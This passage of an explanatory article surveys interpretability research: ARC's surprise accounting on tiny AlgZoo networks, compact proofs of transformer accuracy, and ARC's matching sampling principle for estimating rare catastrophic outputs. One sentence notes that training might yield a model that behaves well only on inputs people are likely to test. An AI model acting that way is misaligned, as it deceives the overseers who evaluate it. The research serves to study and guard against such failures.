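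This plan is still far from working. According to the account, ARC's ideas about pointing out structure to an estimator are half-baked, and ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case.

### AlgZoo

The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and their tasks are simple, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts a network as fully understood when it has an explanation of the network's accuracy whose total surprise, in bits, is no greater than the amount of optimization used to select the network.

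The smallest network in ARC's case study has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It makes about one error in 13,000. ARC proved that the difference between the network's two output scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive. The values of the coefficients depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. If a₀ and a₁ were equal in every region, the sign of the difference would always show which input was smaller. In four of the regions, the sign is correct as long as the right coefficient is larger. The other two regions contain the inputs that are almost equal, so the coefficients have to match closely there.

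ARC then counted what it had to check:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2^11 in each of the other 2 regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation gives the network's accuracy almost exactly, so the surprise given the explanation is close to zero. ARC considers the network fully understood because about 40 bits of selection plausibly went into it. Training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, but ARC did not separately measure the bits this took, so the figure is a judgement. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the upper bound from the weights is 320 bits, which would also have allowed an explanation eight times as long.

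The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5 per cent accurate. It has too many regions for ARC to consider checking them one by one an adequate explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the previous one.

ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. It worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons compute. One, for example, keeps track of the largest number before the latest one. ARC used what it learned to design a larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons get more complex. ARC calls its explanation incomplete because it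 couldn't derive an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy from it.

These tasks don't test ARC's rule for lookup tables, because the position of the second-largest number follows from the input list and the network has no facts to memorize. The closest thing to a table is the explanation of the smallest network, which covers six regions one at a time. ARC accepts this explanation at 40 bits but would reject the same approach for much deeper networks, where the number of regions grows exponentially and listing them would take far more bits than the weights. ARC is applying its comparison with optimization here, but to a list of cases that a general procedure produces. A direct test would need a network of similar size that had memorized a few dozen random facts.

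ARC wants its methods to work on models trained on real data. *Returning to ARC* lists separating "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" among ARC's most ambitious goals. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving these goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC now focuses less on surprise accounting. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a shift towards producing estimates that are more accurate than those from running the network on random inputs. ARC generally considers this easier than full understanding.

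### Surprising compared with what?

The most basic objection is that the score depends on the reference class. Noticing the OR gate adds only 1 bit because ARC considers just AND and OR gates and treats them as equally likely. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would add 4 bits. Requiring the explanation to specify which of the circuit's 15 gates it means would add another 3.9 bits. These changes are small compared with 256 bits, but other choices matter far more. If the reference class contained only networks that had been successfully trained on the club table, the 1,024 right answers would carry no surprise, so there would be nothing to explain.

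Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, concedes that the choice is somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise. He wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, and perhaps some that don't correspond to exact probabilities. That would make the method more flexible but leave more room for disagreement about whether a particular table had the lowest score.

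More recently, ARC has suggested that an explanation could describe a more structured collection of networks, chosen so that the real one looks like a random draw from it. For the athletes, this collection might consist of networks with 1,024 storage weights, each equally likely to hold any of the 16 clubs. Describing the collection takes few bits and is enough to estimate how many pairs of athletes share a club. But it doesn't explain why the network's answers are right, because nearly every other network in the collection would give wrong ones. Explaining that would still take the table's 4,096 bits.

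It is also unclear what "surprise of the explanation" should measure. It could be the explanation's description length, the computation needed to turn the explanation into an estimate, or information gain, which compares how probable the noticed facts were before and after someone pointed them out.

Description length and information gain agree for the Boolean circuit. Each pair of corresponding gates could have been any of four combinations, and the pattern leaves two, so a pair takes 1 bit by either measure. The measures differ when we already expected what we noticed. If we knew in advance that nine gates in ten were ORs, a yes-or-no entry for the final gate would still take 1 bit to write down, but learning that it was an OR would provide only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits.

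Both measures can miss information hidden in the estimating procedure. Suppose someone writes a procedure that already contains all 1,024 clubs and has a switch for using them. The explanation then only has to set the switch, so the network's answers appear to require 1 bit instead of 4,096. Counting computation helps because it includes the procedure's own work. But an analyst who minimized work might accept a table that one who minimized length would reject. In the league with the cipher, the cipher is far shorter than the table of a million clubs, though looking up one athlete's club probably takes less work than encrypting her number.

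Critics have also asked whether surprise accounting is just the minimum description length principle. Hilton replies that the two share a basic idea but address different problems. Minimum description length selects a model for a set of data. Given the Boolean circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, it would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit is much simpler than the real one, but it doesn't explain why the real one always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting takes the network as given and scores explanations of its behaviour. For the random clubs, the two approaches give similar totals, since neither can get much below 4,096 bits.

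We have to know what a network does before we can explain it, which is difficult in practice because we can't run a language model on every possible text, as we can run the circuit on all 256 inputs. Hilton suggests starting from a weaker claim that sampling can support, such as that the circuit outputs TRUE for at least 99 per cent of its inputs. This claim allows up to two exceptions and still carries about 241 bits of surprise, so the 23-bit explanation is probably still the best, and it implies that there are no exceptions. A table of stored facts can't extend a claim in this way. If an analyst has checked 1,014 of the athletes and listed their clubs, her list may be the best explanation of those answers, but it gives her no reason to expect right answers for the other ten.

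## How can a proof about a network deal with the facts it has stored?

A proof has to account for every input that its claim covers, so a proof that a network gives the right club for all 1,024 athletes can't leave any of them out. Running the network on every input always works, but it soon takes too long when inputs combine several names or words. A compact proof is a proof about a network's performance that is much shorter than checking every input.

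Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does its task and used that knowledge to write such proofs. Each proof combines a short general argument with a long calculation. The calculation takes the network's weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Nearly all of the length is in the calculation, so they measure length by counting arithmetic operations. (They treat the network's arithmetic as exact and leave the effects of computer rounding to later work.)

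"Compact" describes how quickly someone can check a proof, not how easily someone can find one. Jason Gross, who led the project, makes this point in Daniel Filan's interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (March 2025). Researchers may spend months studying a network to find a proof, but that doesn't make the proof less compact.

### The largest of four numbers

The task, called Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, K is 4 and each number lies between 0 and 63, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random starting points on less than 2.5 per cent of these sequences. Each transformer has one attention head, which moves information between positions, and no MLP. On average, they give the right answer on 99.92 per cent of all sequences.

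The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number in the sequence a weight that depends almost entirely on the number's size. The weight is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 50 gets about 12 times the weight of 48. The head then copies the most heavily weighted number to the output. A direct path from the last number to the output also contributes, but only a little.

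The brute-force proof uses none of this knowledge and runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy, but every extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64.

The cubic proof relies on the head outputting a weighted average. It replaces a sequence such as 50, 12, 33, 20 with simpler sequences that keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 20, and use at most one other value, such as 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 33, 33, 20. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right, because mixing 12 and 33 cannot make the output worse than using the worse of the two alone. The proof therefore needs to check only about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number, with a few cases for each, assuming the worst possible order. If any check fails, the proof counts all the sequences that depend on it as wrong, so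 it certifies slightly less than the true accuracy.

That one idea accounts for most of the improvement over brute force. Gross told Filan that this first step requires knowing only that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number. Without any understanding of the network, the accuracy one can certify grows in proportion to the computation, so running the network on half the sequences certifies an accuracy of at most 50 per cent. With as many operations as the cubic proof uses, one could run the network on only a tiny fraction of the sequences, which would certify an accuracy of almost zero.

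### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

A proof of less than cubic length can't check every combination of three numbers. It has to split the calculation into parts that each depend on two numbers and assume the worst case for each, even if those worst cases could never occur together.

Suppose the right answer wins by a margin f + g. When the largest number is A, f is 0 and g lies between 9 and 11. When it is B, f is 10 and g lies between −1 and 1. The margin is therefore always at least 9, but adding the lowest f to the lowest g gives a bound of −1, which doesn't prove that the right answer wins. Gross and colleagues instead add g's average in each case to f, which gives 10 for both A and B, then subtract 1, the furthest that g falls below its average. This gives a bound of 9. The method works only when g varies little around its average, and someone who knows how the network works can tell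 where that is true.

They wrote 102 proof strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 shorter variants. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy (%) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2^21 | 34.9 | 2^13 |
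| Sub-cubic, with attention scores reduced to their main pattern | 2^22 | 67.5 | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest bound on attention scores | 2^21 | 31.6 | 2^12 |

The last two proofs save little or nothing on networks this small, but their treatment of the attention scores would scale better to larger ones. In general, the shorter proofs use more knowledge of the network but certify less, because a shorter account of the network leaves out more of it, and the proof has to assume the worst about whatever is missing. Among networks given the same kind of proof, the bound was tighter for those that fitted the explanation better. For one kind of proof, how closely the attention scores followed a single pattern accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bound.

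The reduction in computation grows quickly with longer inputs. For 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and certifies 88.4 per cent accuracy on average.

### How much a proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table shows unexplained dimensionality. Gross and colleagues define it as the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming that the structure used in the proof is correct. To calculate it, they divide the network into parts that the proof explains and parts that it treats as black boxes, then add up the dimensions of the black boxes. For example, a black box that takes one of 64 inputs and returns two numbers has 128 dimensions, because specifying its outputs for every input takes 64 × 2 = 128 numbers.

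The brute-force proof treats the whole network as one black box that returns 64 scores for each of 64^4 sequences, which makes 64^5 = 2^30 dimensions. The cubic proof uses five smaller grids, three with 64 × 64 entries and two with 64 × 4. The total is 12,800, which rounds to the 2^14 in the table.

They find that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and call the relationship suggestive. Part of the relationship follows from the definition, since a proof has to work through every entry of a black box. But they also notice that the parts of the proof they couldn't shorten dealt with parts of the network they didn't understand. The main example is the grid that copies a number to the output. They know that it copies, but not how its weights do this, and all their proofs calculate the full grid. So even for this rule-following network, the proof includes something like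 a residual table.

A proof that treated the toy network's club lookup as a black box from 1,024 names to 16 scores would leave 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 dimensions unexplained. In the simplest of the networks that Dugan and colleagues built, one weight per athlete stores that athlete's club. A proof that used this fact would reduce the total to about 1,024, but no further, because each weight could have held any club. The measure counts numbers and ignores how much information each one holds. In principle, one number with enough digits could hold all 4,096 bits, so the measure is only a rough guide to the size of a residual table.

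### Structureless noise

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. The result follows one simple pattern very closely, because its main component is about 620 times as strong as the next. Removing the main patterns from each of the four matrices leaves a small remainder that looks random. Gross and colleagues call such remainders structureless noise and identify them as a key obstacle to shorter proofs.

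The noise barely affects the network, but this is hard to prove with little computation. Each matrix multiplication in this network adds up 32 products. The sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, times the size of one product if the signs are random, but 32 times if they all agree. A proof that uses only the sizes of the entries has to allow for the case where all the signs agree. Each multiplication widens the gap between the typical case and the worst case by a factor of 5.7, so three widen it by a factor of about 181. In the actual networks, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the certified accuracy fell to almost nothing.

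When a network has no neurons between its matrices, researchers can multiply out the matrices and look at the result. Gross explained to Filan that this becomes much harder when there are neurons in between. Which neurons are active depends on the input, so a proof would have to cover all the ways they might interact, which takes an amount of work comparable to running the network on every input.

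Stored facts, like noise, lack a pattern, but the network needs them to answer correctly. Removing the club table lowers accuracy to one in 16, while removing the noise leaves the answers much the same, and Gross thinks it may even slightly improve the Max-of-K networks. A proof that the answers are right therefore needs the actual content of the facts but only an upper limit on the size of the noise. Researchers can also try to train noise out of a network, as projects Gross was advising attempted to do, but they can't train out the facts without losing the answers.

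Stored facts can be a source of noise when many of them share the same weights. Suppose that when the network looks up one athlete, each of the other 1,023 entries adds 0.01 or −0.01 to the score of a wrong club, and that the right club leads by 1. With random signs, these contributions add up to about 0.32, so the network still gives the right answer. In the worst case they add up to 10.23, so a proof that uses only their size can't certify the answer for any athlete.

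Gross describes the same difficulty for any circuit that matters for some inputs and adds noise for others. Random high-dimensional vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so they interfere little. But the obvious way to confirm this is to compare every pair, which takes 523,776 comparisons for 1,024 athletes. He suggests choosing the vectors systematically, so that a general argument can bound their overlap. The simplest network that Dugan and colleagues built already has this property, since its gates block every row except the right one.

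### What a proof can do with a table

We can apply Gross and colleagues' framework to the toy network and its random clubs, although they did not study a network that had memorized facts. A proof can check every entry, skip some, or establish something that is true whatever the entries are.

Checking every entry gives the strongest result, but it makes the claim long. "The network outputs the largest number" defines every right answer in six words, whereas "the network outputs each athlete's club" also needs a list of each athlete's club, which takes about 4,096 bits for nearly all random tables. The list could go in a separate file, but anyone checking the proof would still have to read the whole file, because a change to a skipped row could make the claim false without causing the check to fail.

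We can check the table with less work, even though we can't shorten it. Running the simplest hand-built network on one name takes 33 × 33 = 1,089 multiplications, so running it on all 1,024 names takes about 1.1 million. Someone who understands the design can instead prove once that the gates pick out the right row, then check that the 33 diagonal weights are 0 and that 1,024 other weights hold the right clubs. These checks take 1,057 comparisons. Understanding how the network stores facts therefore makes the proof about a thousand times shorter, although it doesn't let us derive any of the facts.

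As with the questions about pairs of athletes, a checked table is more useful when a second stage uses its output. Three names give about 1.07 billion possible inputs, but a proof can cover them all with 1,024 checks of the lookups and 16^3 = 4,096 checks of the club combinations, or 5,120 in total. If noise from the lookup reaches the second stage, the proof also has to show that the noise is too small to change the answer.

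Checking each fact once might be feasible even for a large model. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the rate that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with a billion parameters could hold 900 million facts of 4 bits each. Running it on a ten-token question about each fact would take roughly 2 × 10^19 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of what it took to train GPT-3. But this would cover only one wording of each question, and there are far too many possible texts in which a fact might matter to check them one by one.

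A proof can also skip entries and accept a looser bound. If it skips 64 of the 1,024 athletes, it must assume that the network is wrong about all of them, so it can certify at most 960/1,024, or 93.75 per cent. This saves 256 of the 4,096 bits. If the clubs are random, each skipped entry lowers the number of athletes certified by at least one, because the checked entries give no information about the others. If a 500-bit rule gives the right club for all but 64 athletes, a proof that the network follows the rule for the other 960 also certifies 93.75 per cent, but stating the rule and identifying the exceptions takes only about 841 bits, compared with 3,840 for random clubs.

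Skipping athletes weakens the bound more when each question involves several athletes. With 64 athletes unchecked, only 460,320 of the 523,776 pairs contain two checked names, so the bound for pair questions falls to 87.9 per cent. For questions about 20 athletes drawn at random, it falls to about 27 per cent. But the bound also depends on how often each input occurs. If questions about the 64 skipped athletes make up only 1 per cent of all questions, a proof that skips them can still certify 99 per cent. Such a proof can't show that the network never makes a certain mistake, since the mistake could occur in one of the skipped entries.

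The remaining option is to prove something that doesn't depend on what the entries are. Suppose the toy network can output any of 50,000 words. Its lookup stage passes on one of 16 codes, and an output stage turns the code into a word. Checking the output stage on all 16 codes proves that the answer is always the name of a club. This takes 16 checks whether the league has 1,024 athletes or a million, and the proof still holds if someone retrains the network on next season's clubs without changing the output stage. But the claim would also be true if the network gave every athlete the wrong club.

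Such a proof also depends on the lookup always passing on exactly one code, but a misspelled name might produce a mixture. Suppose club A's code gives club A a score of 10, club B 0 and the word "the" 6, while club B's code gives club A 0, club B 10 and "the" 6. Each code on its own produces the right club. In an equal mixture, both clubs score 5 and "the" scores 6, so the network outputs "the". The proof must either cover mixtures or show that they can't occur.

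### Clock arithmetic and groups

Later compact proofs also concern tasks that follow rules. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Gross study networks that do clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2 on a 12-hour clock. Earlier researchers had described the algorithm these networks learn, but they either left the MLP as a black box or listed its output for every input. Listing every output doesn't compress the MLP, so it can't shorten a proof.

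Gross and his colleagues found that the MLP performs numerical integration. It estimates the area under a curve by covering it with narrow boxes and adding up their areas, with each neuron supplying one box. Because the curve repeats, like positions around a circle, shifting all the boxes along it leaves the true area unchanged. Reading off a different answer from the network is equivalent to such a shift, so one argument can cover all the answers. Gross told Filan that the main thing left to prove is that the approximate area is positive.

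The proof for this part of the network takes roughly as many steps as there are weights plus inputs, while brute force takes the number of weights times the number of inputs. With 10,000 of each, that would be 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. The resulting bounds are still fairly loose. Some boxes overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and the researchers don't understand why these errors cancel as well as they do, so the proof can't use the cancellation.

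*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross, extends the approach to groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. The network receives two operations and has to output the single operation equivalent to doing one after the other. Wu and colleagues found that earlier explanations of such networks by other researchers left out much of the networks' internal structure.

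Compact proofs supported the new explanation for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs gave no useful bound turned out not to work in the proposed way. A proof can also fail because of noise, so failure alone doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, but researchers can use it to choose which networks to examine again. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, with the tightness of the bound measuring accuracy and the length of the proof measuring simplicity.

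For the random clubs, a lookup table gives a perfect bound at close to the minimum length, but it would still compare poorly with the proofs for clock arithmetic and groups. A plain table for the 120 rearrangements has 14,400 entries and takes about 99,000 bits, but all the entries follow from a short rule, and symmetry lets one check cover many of them. With the random clubs, each athlete's club has to be checked separately. Comparing proof lengths across tasks would therefore penalize an explanation for the irreducible information in its task. It would be fairer to compare each proof with the shortest one its task allows, though nobody knows how to find that in general.

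Gross hopes that language models have looser symmetries, such as treating synonyms alike. These might let a single check cover many wordings of the same question, though they wouldn't remove any facts from the table.

### Guarantees near a single input

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that search image models for circuits, which are small sets of components responsible for a behaviour. The algorithms prove that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, even when the values fed in from the rest of the model vary within set limits. These circuits have much stronger guarantees of this kind than those found by standard methods.

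*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does something similar for attention in language models. Researchers often identify a mechanism by studying one input, and the method is meant to prove that the mechanism persists when the input changes slightly. It has been applied to GPT-2, but its bounds loosen as the model gets wider. In GPT-2's layer 1, the gap reaches 30.2 percentage points. When the proof must cover the model's scores for its whole vocabulary, it succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, mainly because one step uses a very cautious bound.

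For stored facts, such methods could determine whether the network still gives the right club when the name reaches the lookup slightly distorted, which the table doesn't show. But each guarantee covers only a single input and those near it, so protecting 1,024 facts would take 1,024 guarantees unless someone could show that the lookup handles them all in the same way. A guarantee for inputs near "Michael Jordan" also doesn't cover a sentence that calls him "His Airness".

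### Will proofs scale?

ARC funded the work on Max-of-K but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. Its main argument is that a lack of structure is very hard to prove, even when nobody doubts that the structure is absent. ARC compares the problem to proving that a gas diffuses across a room in a formal model of physics. For a network, the proof would have to rule out an arrangement of small errors that makes them reinforce one another.

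ARC supported its alternative with a heuristic explanation of the same Max-of-K model. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof, but estimates the errors that a proof would have to bound. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are, though they are not guaranteed.

Gross agrees with much of this. He told Filan that he doesn't expect useful compact proofs about today's deployed language models, except perhaps proofs that run the model on nearly every input and merge a few almost identical cases, such as two capitalizations of the same word. He thinks that relying on most existing explanations of language models for anything more ambitious would make the bound useless. He compares the problem to explaining how a person grows, which requires describing the growth processes and also showing that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could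 stop them.

Gross was also working on proofs based on crosscoders, which are wide, shallow networks that describe a model's activity across all its layers as a combination of a few active features. The proof would treat this description as complete and then put an upper bound on how much any two features interact. This would take roughly as much computation as running the model once, multiplied by the square of the number of features. Gross expected the bounds to be worthless as proofs unless there were nearly as many features as inputs, but he hoped researchers could use the largest interactions to find what they had failed to explain. Stored facts would increase the computation needed. If each fact needed its own feature, doubling the number of facts would quadruple the number of pairs to check.

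He disagrees with ARC about whether the obstacles are permanent. He says he has not found a "fundamental total obstacle" in theory to scaling proofs up, provided developers are willing to change the network. They would train away the noise that does nothing and rearrange the rest so that what now works on average works systematically. He thinks this might be worth the effort where the stakes are extremely high. He also sees a role for combining the approaches, using proofs for the structured parts of a network and sampling or heuristic estimates for the rest, though he notes that ARC sees its own work differently.

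He wants proofs because they can rule out far more than they explicitly state. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". An attacker who could run any code in the browser could make it print, so the proof also rules out such attacks, whereas evidence that unwanted printing is very rare would not.

ARC's objection applies mainly to noise and only indirectly to stored facts. Checking the clubs of 1,024 athletes doesn't require a proof that structure is absent, because each run of the network includes any noise present. The objection becomes serious when a proof has to cover inputs that nobody has listed. Developers who are willing to change the network could store its facts in a layout like that of the simplest hand-built network, where each fact has a known place and can't interfere with the others. Nobody knows what drawbacks such a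 layout would have in a large model.

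## Can unstructured detail be left to computation instead of being written down?

An explanation can leave out a detail that somebody could calculate later. Surprise accounting doesn't allow for this, and adds 4 bits for each athlete's club whether or not anyone asks about that athlete. In 2025 ARC changed its approach and began to look for explanations that describe only a network's structure. An algorithm would take the explanation and the weights as input, and calculate whatever unstructured detail it needed to estimate the network's average output.

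The obvious way to estimate an average is to run the network on random inputs. ARC wants its algorithm to be at least as accurate as this sampling with the same amount of computing. ARC's earlier work on estimates had no such benchmark, so nobody could say when a method was good enough.

### Where sampling fails

ARC is mainly interested in rare disasters. Suppose a second program labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average label is the probability of a catastrophe. If this is one in 10^18, it would take about 10^18 random inputs to find a single case. But suppose someone analyses both programs and finds that the label is 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and that each holds one time in a million. Multiplying the probabilities gives 10^−18, and measuring the three conditions separately takes only about 3 million runs.

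This estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If one hidden cause could bring about all three at once, the true probability might be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The explanation therefore has to describe how the parts of the network are related as well as how often each is active. ARC doesn't expect people to understand such an explanation. It might be as long as the network and just as hard to read, because only the algorithm has to use it.

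### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, says that every network architecture has a suitable estimator G. For any parameters θ, there is also an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, that makes G accurate. Someone chooses an error tolerance ε, and G may then take as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, or a fixed multiple of that. Its estimate must satisfy

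(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance,

where the variance measures how much the network's output varies between random inputs. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples. For a network that answers "yes" about half the time, the variance is 1/4. With ε = 0.01, G has time for about 10,000 runs, and its squared error can be at most 0.000025, which is an error of half a percentage point.

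G must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability, even though the principle includes this undefined word. Roughly, a mechanistic method deduces the average from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, and a simple argument from its structure gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs with the other million.

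In a June 2026 account, a member of ARC applies the same rule inside the network. If two neurons were active together on 100 samples, the estimator isn't allowed to infer that they usually are. It can check randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them. The rule is this strict because training might have produced a model that behaves well only on the inputs people are likely to try. ARC makes an exception for facts about the world the inputs come from, such as how often people ask for help with homework, which someone has to measure.

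A mechanistic estimate can still be very wrong. The June 2026 account gives the example of estimating how many numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. One can presume that even and odd counts are equally common and that one number's result gives no information about another's, then correct the estimate for each number checked. Mathematicians have proved the first presumption but not the second. If the second is false, the estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC is betting that there would then be a further argument that could be added to the explanation to fix the estimate.

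### A circuit with ten inputs that matter

ARC illustrates the principle with a circuit that has 100 binary inputs. Working forward through the circuit and treating each gate's inputs as independent gives an estimate that it outputs 1 for 50 per cent of inputs, but the true figure is about 49 per cent. With 2^100 possible inputs, a gap this large can't be a coincidence, so the circuit must have structure that the estimate missed.

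Different gates may share inputs. For "(A and B) and (B and C)", treating the two halves as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because both halves contain B. Once the explanation includes this fact, the estimator can correct its figure without running the circuit.

Another possibility is that only 10 of the inputs affect the output. The circuit is then equivalent to a table with 1,024 rows. If a coin toss had decided the output in each row, the number of 1s would typically differ from 512 by about 16. The actual number is 502, or 49 per cent, which is only 10 away, so the exact figure needs no further explanation. ARC calls it part of the circuit's "unexplainable randomness". The explanation names the 10 inputs, which takes about 44 bits, and leaves out the 49 per cent. The estimator then runs the circuit on all 1,024 settings of these inputs and gets the exact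 answer. With 1,024 random samples instead, the typical error would be about 1.6 percentage points.

Suppose the estimator is limited to 512 runs. It checks 512 different settings and assumes the rest are half 1s and half 0s. If it finds 240 1s, its estimate is (240 + 256)/1,024, or 48.4 per cent. Extrapolating from the checked settings would give 240/512, or 46.9 per cent. For a random table, the estimator's typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

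Halving the error with 512 runs is a fairly modest gain, but for a random table, this is the number of runs at which sampling comes closest to the estimator. With only 64 runs, the estimator's typical error is 1.5 points and sampling's is 6.3, because the estimator starts from a good guess and sampling starts from nothing. With 1,024 runs, the estimator has no error. Because of cases like the one with 512 runs, ARC proposes only to match sampling in general, but it expects to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

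But sampling does better than the estimator if the explanation misses something. Suppose the circuit outputs 1 for every setting, but the explanation includes only the fact that 10 inputs matter. After 512 runs, the estimator would return 75 per cent, while sampling would return the correct 100. ARC would reply that a table of 1,024 identical outputs has a short explanation, which the estimator should have been given. Sampling works without anyone finding that explanation, since a random sample is usually representative whatever the structure is. According to the principle, an adequate explanation always exists, but that doesn't help someone who can't find it.

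### Questions the explanation can't anticipate

As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer, "49 per cent", and the estimator could output it. To prevent this, ARC adds a second input to the network, the context c, which works like a question. The estimator has to give the network's average output for a randomly chosen c, using the same explanation for every c.

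For the toy network, the question might be what share of a random set of athletes plays for club A. There are 2^1,024 possible sets, so an explanation within the length limit could not list all the answers. It has to contain information that helps answer most questions, such as where the network stores the clubs. The safeguard would be weak if there were only a few possible questions, say 16, because the explanation could just list the answers.

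The accuracy requirement applies to the average over all questions, so the estimator can be badly wrong about a few of them. ARC says it couldn't demand accuracy on every question, because a question might contain a whole computer program whose structure no explanation written in advance could describe. But someone worried about one particular behaviour isn't asking a random question, so a guarantee about the average would not, on its own, cover their question.

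### Room for the stored facts

The estimator receives the weights as well as the explanation, so it already has access to the network's stored facts. For the athletes, the explanation could specify which weights store the clubs and how to read them, without including the table's 4,096 bits, and treat the clubs as otherwise random. Suppose the estimator must estimate what fraction of a set of 512 athletes are at club A, and has time to look up 128 of them. It counts those at club A, adds 1/16 of the remaining 384, and divides by 512. Its typical error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 128 random samples. With time for 512 lookups, it gives the exact answer.

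The explanation could also include the table, since it is allowed to be as long as the parameters. Based on the storage capacity Morris and colleagues measured, everything a model has memorized would take up less than a quarter of an explanation as long as the model's 16-bit weights.

ARC gives two reasons for this limit on length. It wants to build the explanation during training, so updating the explanation should take no longer than updating the weights. ARC also thinks it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to have much more structure than its own size. The June 2026 account makes explicit that whenever the model learns a fact, that fact would be added to the explanation, even if people don't know it. If a model had learned that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, an estimator without that fact could not predict the harm from recommending the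 chemical.

This makes the matching sampling principle more lenient towards tables than surprise accounting. In the league where a 500-bit rule and 64 exceptions determine the clubs, a plain 4,096-bit table is three thousand bits too long by surprise accounting, but it is acceptable under the matching sampling principle if it fits within the limit. The limit does exclude tables that grow faster than the network. Doubling the number of athletes doubles the club table but roughly quadruples the number of pair questions, so a list of answers to all of them would eventually exceed any fixed multiple of the weights.

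The 49 per cent was an accident, whereas training selected the stored clubs because they were correct. This matters when estimating how often the toy network is right. If the explanation treats the network's answers as random, the estimator starts from 1/16. After finding that the answers for the first 512 athletes are all correct, it still applies 1/16 to the other 512 and returns (512 + 32)/1,024, or 53 per cent, although the true figure is 100. To avoid this error, the explanation has to include the effect of training. ARC's rule is that an explanation should leave out accidents but report anything unusual that the training process caused.

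The explanation could apparently do this just by stating that training had made the stored clubs correct. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check such statements. In its more practical version of the principle, an explaining algorithm runs alongside training, observes each step and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. The estimate has to be accurate on average over the random choices made in training, so the guarantee applies to the whole procedure, even if nobody can verify a particular explanation.

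ARC defends this with a case where a short verifiable explanation may not exist. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is, by chance, unusually high. The explaining algorithm can record this during training, but has no concise way to prove it from the finished weights. Requiring verifiable explanations would multiply the estimator's running time by the length of the parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. Without them, anyone relying on an estimate would have to trust the explaining algorithm, and nobody has built one for a realistic network.

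### Random half-spaces

ARC's first successful test was a geometry problem: finding what share of all directions lies within 90 degrees of every one of several randomly chosen directions. In a plane, the share is a quarter for two directions at right angles and a third for two that are 60 degrees apart. With many directions in a high-dimensional space, the share depends on many small overlaps. The problem is equivalent to finding how often a one-layer network with random weights outputs only zeros.

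Its algorithm considers the directions one at a time. At each step, it approximates the condition so far by a simple polynomial, and at the end it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. This matches or beats sampling for the same amount of computing. ARC has used similar methods to estimate how often a random logical formula is true, and has since described them as fairly general methods for averages of random products.

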